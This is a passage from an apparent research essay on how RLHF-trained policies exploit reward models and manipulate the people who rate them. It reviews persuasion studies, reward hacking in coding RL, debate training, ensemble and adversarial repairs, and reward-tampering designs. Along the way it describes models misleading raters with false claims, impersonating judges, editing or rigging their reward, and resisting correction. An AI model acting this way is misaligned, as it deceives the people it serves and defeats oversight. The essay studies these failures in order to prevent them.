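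| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Telling the model to make up information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Larger models did better, but the gains came slowly. From a baseline of 10.6 points for the leading models of the time, the fitted line predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points. Among commercial models, which differ in post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text), size had no reliable effect. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably came from post-training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

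Hackenburg and colleagues trained the persuasion reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's belief, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. By the formula above, best-of-12 sampling has a KL divergence of only about 1.6 per reply. Real people did change their minds more, so this light search did more than exploit errors in the reward model. It made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but made commercial models only a little more persuasive.

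The argument is therefore stronger for training than for size. A policy becomes more persuasive mainly when its developers train it in ways that favour persuasion, which they may do unintentionally. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what made the later GPT-4o more convincing.

A model can persuade people without misleading them. The models that changed the most minds made the most factual claims, and a participant who changes their mind after hearing accurate facts has learned something. But accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points and used 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product of saying more, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.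 A policy optimized to convince people could therefore come to mislead them even if the falsehoods themselves don't make it more convincing.

### Debaters against chatbots

The other premise is that people's judgement won't keep up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. The researchers paid people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, to argue by text against the same kind of audience. The debaters chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and newer AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

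The models' advantage came from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. A paid rater with a search engine would probably notice more of the false claims.

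Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This decline matters less for training than for elections, because raters and chatbot users usually give feedback right after reading an answer, when the influence is strongest.

In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people and did not train the models on the participants' ratings. The results show how well a policy could influence its overseers if training pushed it that way, but not how quickly ordinary RLHF increases that influence.

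### Is exploiting a reward model mostly harmless?

How fast a failure grows matters less if it does little damage. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that model exploitation is a serious risk because most plans for aligning AI rely on helper models to train or check the main model, which will probably exploit them. The essay rates this risk as high for RL on a learned reward model, where training directly rewards exploitation, and as low to medium for imitation learning, where the incentive is weak.

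The essay led to a debate in which another alignment researcher argued that exploitation mainly makes RLHF more expensive. Suppose a policy discovers a phrase that its reward model overrates. The policy starts using the phrase, raters mark down the answers that contain it, and the retrained reward model no longer favours it. The policy may then find another exploit, which the next batch of ratings corrects. The reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy writes.

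On this view, exploits increase the number of labels that developers need but are otherwise harmless. They also appear early, because even a weak policy can stumble on one. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them, since they make products worse. The critic accepted that RLHF also needs people who can withstand the policy's attempts to fool them, but considered this a different problem.

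Gao and colleagues' formula for RL gives a sense of how much fresh labels could help. If developers replace the reward model k times at equal intervals, each one has to support only a distance of d/k, and the total gain becomes

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, optimisation against a single reward model has lost all its gain by the time the KL divergence reaches 55. Using four reward models in turn would give a gain of 5.1 at the same distance. The formula assumes that distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the first, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

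The essay's defender agreed with much of this. With regular human feedback, the worst outcome would probably be a policy that moves from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful. But the defender thought labels could cost too much. If raters have to correct most exploits one by one, the number of labels might grow exponentially with how hard the task is. RLHF so far has mostly drawn out abilities the model already had. Teaching a model to do something better than any person would take far more training, and human feedback might arrive too slowly to stop the exploits. On tasks too complex for people to judge, raters couldn't correct exploits at all.

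The critic replied that RLHF was working well in practice and seemed to need fewer labels as models grew. Another participant doubted that a model would have to be taught new abilities to outperform humans, since it may need to be smarter than the people whose writing it predicts.

They also disagreed about Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The critic thought DPO should remove the problem, while the defender suspected the problem would survive in a less visible form. The defender seems to have been right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this type also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fits the results when GPT-4's preferences are used as the gold score. Even without a reward model to exploit, a policy can generalise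 wrongly from the comparisons.

The deeper disagreement was about what a model learns from exploits. The defender argued that rewarding unwanted behaviour in training strengthens a part of the model that works against people's interests. Later feedback might remove that part or only train it to hide better. The critic saw no strong reason to expect this, and thought that brief rewards for one exploit after another would have little effect on how the model behaved elsewhere. This was only part of the defender's case, and the defender would have remained concerned even if developers restarted the policy from scratch after each update to the reward model.

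### What models learn from cheating on tests

Later experiments are relevant to that disagreement. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) trained models on coding tasks with loopholes in the automatic tests. The models that learned to reward hack, meaning to pass the tests without solving the task, went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. The reward did not come from a learned model of anyone's judgement, so the cheating was neither model exploitation nor overseer manipulation.

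The effect has been harder to produce elsewhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They planted three loopholes in a set of programming tasks. Some models were given instructions that described the loopholes and told them not to exploit any. Others learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts.

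Most of the models whose instructions described the loopholes learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst, a model with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved in 12.8% of cases overall, mostly because of a 65% rate on a single test called Frame Colleague. A comparison model trained without loopholes also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. In two of the larger models, the artificial documents increased misbehaviour before any RL. When given both documents and instructions, the largest model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

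Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts cheating regularly. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests, and used a complete set to check its real progress. The share of incomplete tests passed rose to 86%, while the share of complete tests passed peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall in real performance with learned reward models.

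At each stage, the researchers also asked the model about a fixed set of programs. It first got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to get a wrong program accepted, all before cheating became common. In one example, the model submitted an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. Early in training, it described this as a correct solution. Later, it said that the trick was not a solution but would pass.

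When the team switched to rewarding real correctness, the cheating subsided, but the model could still explain how to exploit the tests. It quickly resumed cheating when the old reward returned. This supports the defender's worry that later correction can suppress a behaviour without removing what produced it. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since it answered when the researchers asked. Versions of the model that scored higher on questions about exploiting the tests also misbehaved more in other areas, though this doesn't establish that one caused the other.

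Cheating on a test may be a special case, because the model can recognise it as cheating. A policy that has learned to apologise in every answer has much less reason to expect its developers to object to the habit. The coding results are therefore most relevant to exploits that a policy recognises as exploits, and these will probably become more common as policies get better at reasoning about how developers score their outputs.

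The same reasoning applies to manipulation. The booking chatbot that lied to users could see the error message, so it also earned reward for something it could recognise as wrong. If rewarding a model for knowingly cheating makes it behave worse in general, rewarding it for knowingly lying should be at least as dangerous.

When people can judge the answers and developers keep collecting their ratings, each new batch of ratings helps correct model exploitation but rewards any answer that still misleads the raters. Manipulation is therefore the worse problem for chatbots trained this way. Exploitation could be worse where corrections come too slowly, or too late, as with an agent that plans one irreversible action.

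## Repairing the learned model, and what repair leaves behind

New ratings correct model exploitation only after it has happened, and they cost money, so developers also try to prevent it. They can keep the policy away from answers that the reward model misjudges, or make the reward model misjudge fewer answers.

### Keeping the policy where the model is accurate

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit drift, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked no better than stopping training early. It also widened the gap between the model score and the gold score at any given KL divergence, so they left it out of their other RL runs.

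Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a limit that doesn't depend on distance from the starting model. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a slightly different answer would score far lower. Let J be the policy's average reward. Its gradient, ∇J, describes how J responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and the length of the gradient, ‖∇J‖, is large where the reward is steep. Their method trains the policy to

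maximise: J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the price of steepness. This steers training towards broad plateaus. It makes each update of the policy slower, but writing the answers takes so much longer that the difference hardly matters.

The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The chat column shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano rated the policy's answer above a reference answer. The other two columns show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the reward came from a fixed rule or from a small AI judge.

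| Limit during training | Chat | Maths, rule as reward | Maths, AI judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no RL | 20.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 21.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy got almost every problem wrong but still fooled the AI judge, which had the correct answers to compare with. In a similar run, a smaller policy fooled the judge with large numbers of brackets and invented HTML tags. When the reward came from a rule instead, the KL penalty did not help, which is consistent with recent training recipes that omit it.

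Ackermann and colleagues' theory covers continuous actions rather than text, so the case for using the method on text depends on these experiments. They also warn that the method could favour a plateau where the reward is wrong. A mistake that most raters make probably produces such a plateau. If raters trust confident wording, for example, almost any confident wording will score well, and the gradient penalty will not steer the policy away from it.

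### Averaging several models

Separately trained reward models make partly different mistakes, so an answer that exploits one may score poorly with another. Developers can therefore use the average score of several models as the reward, and can also subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. Suppose each of N models has an error with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

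σ² · (1/N + ρ · (N − 1)/N)

Averaging four models cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 62.5% if the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can cut the variance below half. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, a panel of four was equivalent to about one and a half independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

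Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose every model gives an answer 7 points. The answer may deserve 7, or it may deserve only 4. The scores are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that developers need outside evidence of quality, such as an exact check of the answer.

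They also had five models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the five models' scores instead of using one model's raised the share of problems with a correct choice by about 3 percentage points, and the chosen answers were less overrated. Five other ways of using the scores, including taking the lowest one, did not clearly beat the plain average. Averaging still led to a correct choice on only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so these figures may not carry over to stronger models.

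### Training a second policy to find exploits

Disagreement between reward models is more useful for finding exploits than for judging ordinary answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured the disagreement between two reward models that differed only in the random order of their training data. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to provoke disagreement.

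Their method, Adv-RM, trains such a policy as an attacker. If r₁ is the reward model under attack and r₂ is another reward model, the attacker's reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

as long as r₁ scores the answer higher than it scores a typical one. Otherwise, the attacker gets a much lower reward. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker gains most from answers that r₂ scores very badly. The researchers then add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer that they automatically mark as better. They train a new reward model on the enlarged dataset and attack that one too.

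The attacker beat three of the leading reward models of early 2025. It produced pairs of answers for each model, and human annotators reversed the model's ranking in 100% of pairs for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion one and 79% for the 340-billion one. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the middle one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. These are clear cases of model exploitation, because people rejected the answers when they saw them.

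After two rounds of retraining, the attacker no longer succeeded. AI judges rated policies trained on the repaired reward model as improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. In a test with a simulated overseer, the best quality reached during training was only slightly higher than before, and the main benefit was that quality did not fall afterwards. The whole procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF.

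Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses answers that all the reward models overrate. These include many answers that would mislead people. Both reward models learn from human comparisons, so an answer that people wrongly approve of will tend to score well with both, and the attacker gets little reward for finding it.

### Asking people about things that have not happened

Adv-RM labels its suspicious answers automatically. In ReQueST, an older method introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), a person labels them before the policy has acted on anything. This addresses the problem that raters can't correct an exploit they have never seen, which came up earlier with the agent that plans a harmful exploit.

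ReQueST first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions. It uses this to generate imaginary sequences of events, and a person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent acts on the learned reward only after this process ends.

The imaginary sequences are of four kinds:

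- sequences on which several reward models disagree most
- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which are likely to expose exploits
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which test whether the model recognises danger
- sequences that differ most from those already labelled

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. Methods that collected feedback only on behaviour in the training environment never learned that the trap was dangerous, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to be hard for the other methods, and the feedback came from a program with access to the true reward, not from a person.

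A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), used real people's feedback and reported about a tenth as many unsafe incidents as reinforcement learning usually causes. The method still assumes that people can recognise an unsafe situation. They would give a good label to an imagined plan that only looks good, just as they did to the robot hand that appeared to be holding an object.

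People must also be able to understand the imaginary scenes. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when the scenes were fully realistic, but in the trap task it needed scenes that the agent could not have reached during training. A search for an advanced agent's exploits would probably need scenes that are both unfamiliar and realistic, and producing them requires a very good model of the world.

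### Fresh labels on what the policy does now

The most direct repair is to have people rate the current policy's answers and then retrain the reward model on those ratings. Gao and colleagues' formula suggested that this should help a great deal if each new reward model is as good as the first. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested it over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model compared the answers, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy.

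The gap between the model score and the simulated raters' score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the raters' score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even under optimisation that strong. But most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of exploitation remained with every method the researchers tried.

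Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, rather than only the newest ones, made a large difference. So did restarting each policy from the original model, which worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation, even with a better reward model, partly because long training had left too little variety in their answers. The critic in the debate described earlier expected new ratings to remove one exploit after another. These results support that view for the reward model, but a policy that has already learned an exploit may be harder to repair.

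As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the simulated raters' score also served as the true score, so the results can't show what happens to human error as the model improves.

### Does repair turn exploitation into manipulation?

These results might suggest the pessimistic conclusion that a policy that can no longer exploit the reward model will mislead people instead. On this argument, repair removes the model's departures from human judgement, but human judgement has its own errors, and continued optimisation finds them.

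We can use the best-of-16 example to check how much of this follows. In that example, true quality had a variance of 1, human error 0.25 and model error 0.75. The table shows what happens when repair removes all the model error.

| | Best of 16, before repair | Best of 16, after repair | Best of 1,000, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.25 | 1.58 | 2.90 |
| Human error | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
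| Model error | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Model score | 2.50 | 1.97 | 3.62 |

Repair helps, because the winner's true quality rises by 0.33 points. It also makes the winner rely more on human error, which rises by 0.08 points. Most of the search that used to go into finding model errors now finds better answers, and a smaller part finds answers that people overrate. In general, the human error in the winning answer is

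mₙ · V_h / √(V_q + V_h + V_m)

where mₙ is the average highest value among n standard normal draws, and V_q, V_h and V_m are the variances of quality, human error and model error. As V_m shrinks, the result grows. The same formula with V_q on top gives the winner's quality, so both grow by the same proportion, about 26% here.

Exploitation of human error increases only slightly after the repair if the developer keeps searching among 16 answers. But a better reward model gives the developer a reason to optimise harder. With 1,000 answers, exploitation of human error is more than twice what it was before the repair, although true quality has also more than doubled.

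Human errors can also have heavy tails. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that raters themselves overrate by 50 points. A perfect model of the raters will overrate it too. As the search grows from 1,000 to 10,000 answers, the winner's average true quality falls from about 2.6 to 1.4, as it did earlier when only the model overrated the phrase. In this case, further optimisation does shift from improving answers to misleading people, and repairing the model cannot prevent this.

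In practice, each step of the argument holds only in part. Limits on drift don't correct the model's errors, ensembles keep the errors their members share, and some exploitation remained even after four rounds of fresh labels. How much error people contribute depends on the task. Anyone watching could see that the robot had opened the wrong drawer, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved nearly half of the incorrect programs after training.

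Optimisation also does not always make people's errors matter more. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training against a fixed automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Wrong answers that pass contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are, which tends to make them more common still. What the policy learns from correct answers also affects the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Learning to produce correct answers instead of rejected ones can raise the probability of accepted mistakes by a larger proportion than that of correct answers, which increases this share. If this learning favours correct answers over accepted mistakes, it can be enough to reduce the share. For example, a policy that learns a sound method of solving problems may stop guessing.

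The developer can't tell from the training record which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that the record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, however much data the developer collects from the same check. They also prove that no adjustment based on this record alone, including a limit on drift, can be guaranteed to reduce accepted mistakes without also reducing correct answers. The proofs concern automatic checks, but the same reasoning applies to a perfect model of raters who approve all good answers and some bad ones.

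Audits that establish whether some of the accepted answers are correct can help, but more approvals from the same raters would not. Moya and colleagues used audits to correct the direction of training, and in tests that included a language model, accepted mistakes became less common and correct answers more common. When people judge the policy, an audit requires someone who can judge better than the usual raters, or a fact to check the answer against.

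The best-of-16 example also ignores the possibility that a policy changes the people who rate it. Its human error is a fixed property of each answer, and choosing an answer has no effect on the next rating. In a deployed system, the fresh ratings may come from people who have spent months using the policy. If it has made them easier to satisfy, an accurate new reward model will reproduce their lower standards. Fresh labelling is the repair that brings the model closest to people's judgement, but it can then allow the policy's influence on people to raise its own reward, which a frozen model would have prevented.

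### Kuaishou's viewers as the reward

Kuaishou's video recommender is a large-scale example of moving away from a reward model. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, the company added rewards based on viewers' real behaviour because the policy could exploit the reward model, and because generating and scoring extra recommendations took so much computing that the team could do it for only 1% of users.

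The new reward depends mainly on how long someone plays a video. To correct for video length, the system compares each video with others of similar length in the same viewer's history. A video scores 0.8 if the viewer played it for longer than they played 80% of the others. The top quarter of videos in each training batch count as good examples, and videos that viewers explicitly disliked count as bad ones. The system ignores the rest.

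The results depended on which system had recommended the videos that viewers reacted to. When the engineers used only reactions to videos chosen by the older recommendation system, time in the app rose by 0.17%, but comments fell by 5%. When they included reactions to OneRec's own choices, time in the app rose by 0.23% and comments by 6.4%. This fits the idea that feedback is most useful when it is about the current policy's behavior.

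The engineers then compared the two kinds of reward in live tests. The figures below are for the main Kuaishou app and show changes from the previous version of OneRec.

| | Reward model | Viewers' behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.65% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| New follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
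| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

The reward based on viewers' behaviour did slightly better on time in the app, which Kuaishou treats as the most important measure, and the reward model did much better on comments. But the reward model combined several goals, while the new reward was based mostly on playing time, so the test can't show how much the company gained by removing the model's errors. All three versions also had a new architecture, which accounts for some of the improvement over the old system.

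The version that Kuaishou deployed used only viewers' behaviour. In a one-week test, time spent in the app rose by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on a lighter version. In a separate test where the new system handled every request, likes, comments and shares rose sharply, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% and 37% on the two apps. The report treats this fall as a serious problem.

Nobody tested whether the system had changed its viewers. People may have stayed longer because the videos suited them better or because they had got into the habit of watching more, and one week of engagement figures can't separate these explanations. The reward has a partial safeguard, since it compares viewers with their own past. A policy that makes someone watch everything for longer earns extra reward only until that person's history includes the longer viewing. But the reward would keep favoring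 a policy that gives viewers a taste for whatever the policy can supply most easily.

The team now wants the system to optimise long-term value directly, instead of relying on a rule that links playing time to long-term value. Like any longer planning horizon, this change would also let training reward slow changes in viewers that a score for a single video can't capture.

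## Removing the reason to influence people

Repairing the learned model of the overseer does not stop a policy from gaining approval by misleading or changing people. Developers can address this in three ways. They can help people judge better, so that fewer tricks work. They can prevent a policy's influence on people from affecting its reward, so that it gains nothing by changing anyone. Or they can let that influence affect reward, but subtract reward for the changes the policy causes.

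### Giving the judge a critic

A second judge can help, but the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to get around the judge that filtered their training data. Debate instead has one debater propose an answer and another attack it, so the judge doesn't have to find every flaw alone.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model's verdicts as the reward. The judge was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The model being trained, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both debaters. As "Alice" it solved the problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. The judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. If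 six favoured Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

The policy's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without Bob and 74.7% with Bob, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% that came from training on the correct answers. The larger difference appeared after the peak, when accuracy without Bob fell even as the judge's verdicts became more and more favourable. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions in that setup contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters most when nobody knows the right answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

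Debate made the overseer harder to mislead if the judge counts as the overseer, or made a learned model harder to exploit if the judge stands in for people. Either way, this doesn't show how well people would judge such debates, and the earlier studies that Kenton and colleagues cite had mixed results. In the first experiments, short debates between people did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In a later study, debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

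The critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but left Bob less room to explain subtle errors. Some versions of Bob's instructions said to confirm correct solutions, but Bob was rewarded for winning and learned to quibble about the wording of problems instead. The researchers think debate training will probably teach the players to trick the judge unless developers restrict them.

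They also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Bob fooled this judge with invented quotations. Letting Alice reply to Bob improved both the verdicts and the solutions, although these replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the ordinary judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was. Bob improved only slowly, although the same policy quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when rewarded only for that. A critic can therefore know that an answer is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge. People may be just as hard to convince of the truth, since they rarely noticed false claims in the persuasion experiments.

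Because the judge never changed, the study also says nothing about whether debate would protect people from gradual influence.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can edit

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs in which an agent gains nothing by interfering with its reward, however capable it is. Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

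θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_d should be 1 and θ_r should be −1. But the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If it passes the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the numbers between −1 and 1. An ordinary RL agent sets both numbers to 1 and then collects everything.

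The two numbers stand for whatever currently decides the reward. In a deployed chatbot, that could be a reward model that developers keep updating with users' ratings. An agent could change that reward model by influencing the users. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a version of the same problem.

One solution is to judge every plan by the reward function the agent has now. At step k, the agent maximises

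sum over later steps t of R(Sₜ; θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and θₖ is the current pair of numbers. Changing the numbers later adds nothing to this sum. However, an agent that foresees a change also knows that it will start working towards something else. It therefore protects its current reward function, avoids the user and gathers rocks. To prevent this, the design has to make the agent plan as if its reward function would never change. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the switches. It walks past the user, receives the correction and then gathers diamonds.

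The guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect it, the agent might gain by editing it to look more cooperative. The guarantee also assumes that reward depends on the state of the world, not on the later reward function. Even when both assumptions hold, the agent has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user stood off its route, it would keep collecting rocks. A recommender built this way would plan as if viewers' tastes were fixed, so it would have no reason to polarise anyone, but it could still do so by accident.

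Another design, direct learning, treats the intended reward as a fact about the user that the agent can't alter. What the user says or does is only evidence about that fact. If the agent trusts the user, it goes to the user's square as soon as possible to find out what to collect.

Whether this works depends on the designer's assumptions about how people's feedback relates to what they want. The agent can't learn this relation from data, because it never observes the intended reward. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to want praise or honest criticism. The designer assumes that users who want praise approve of a flattering answer 80% of the time, and users who want criticism 20% of the time. A thumbs up on a flattering answer then raises the probability that the user wants praise to 80%. But if weeks of flattery have made both kinds of user approve 80% of the time, the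 thumbs up is no evidence of what the user wants, and the probability should stay at 50%. Wrong assumptions can also lead the agent to dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

The remaining design uses the reward function the user would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, and it optimises for diamonds whatever happens later. Influencing the real user doesn't change what the user would have said under the harmless policy.

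This counterfactual design needs an accurate prediction of what people would have said, though it needs no assumption about how feedback reflects their wishes. The way people give feedback must be learnable and must work the same in the real and imagined cases. The design can also make the agent ignore legitimate complaints. If a user objects to a mistake the agent made yesterday, the agent may disregard the objection because the user would not have made it under the harmless policy. Under both learning designs, the agent still has a reason to gather information, and it might do so in ways people dislike, such as interrogating them.

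None of these designs stops an agent from giving its reward function false information about the state of the world. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick fake pictures of diamonds over its own camera view, much as the robot hand positioned itself to fool its evaluators. One proposed remedy computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, because an agent that planted a fake can represent it internally as fake. Designers would have to read those beliefs correctly, and the failed probe in Wen and colleagues' study suggests that this could be hard in a language model.

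### Rigging the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a precise test for whether an agent can steer what it learns about its own goal. After a complete history h of actions and observations, a learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function. For a given policy π, average the learned reward function over the histories that π could produce:

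sum over h of P(h | π) · (average reward function learned from h)

The process is *riggable* if this average depends on the agent's policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the reward function but can't change it.

In one example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents always agree, it is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.

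An agent can prefer rigging even when it leads to a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point, whichever career the child pursues. The child still asks her, because that leads to a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to a reward of only 1. Yet asking the father would have been the better action for both a future banker and a future doctor.

Avoiding this kind of rigging isn't enough, because an unriggable process can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn its reward when the other side wins. Each side still has a 50% chance of being the one whose victory earns the reward, so the average above doesn't change. But the program now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

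Armstrong and colleagues put the career example into a grid where an agent loses 0.1 points for every step. An agent that asks nobody gives equal weight to both careers. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, which pursued the career the mother would have named.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
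|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Each answer equally likely, always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent knows what its parents would say and avoids asking them. As long as it hasn't asked, it can count half the banker's reward, so it goes straight for the money.

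A policy that trains on new ratings from its own users is in the same position as an ordinary agent, because its behaviour affects the ratings that define its goal. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Rating an action the policy did not take

Developers can weaken the link between an action and the rating it earns while still collecting feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which the policy chooses two actions independently at each step. The policy carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

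Suppose an assistant can do a task properly, which the user values at 1, or flatter the user, which is worth 0 but adds 5 points to the next rating. In ordinary training, flattery earns 5 and proper work earns 1. Now suppose the assistant flatters the user half the time, but asks the user to rate an action chosen separately from the one it took. Flattery then adds an average of 2.5 points to the rating of either action, so proper work averages 3.5, flattery averages 2.5, and training favours proper work.

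The same cancellation works for any policy. If δ(k) is the honest rating of the proposed action k, and c is the amount that the action actually taken adds to it, then

average of (δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k) = average of δ(k) · ∇log π(k)

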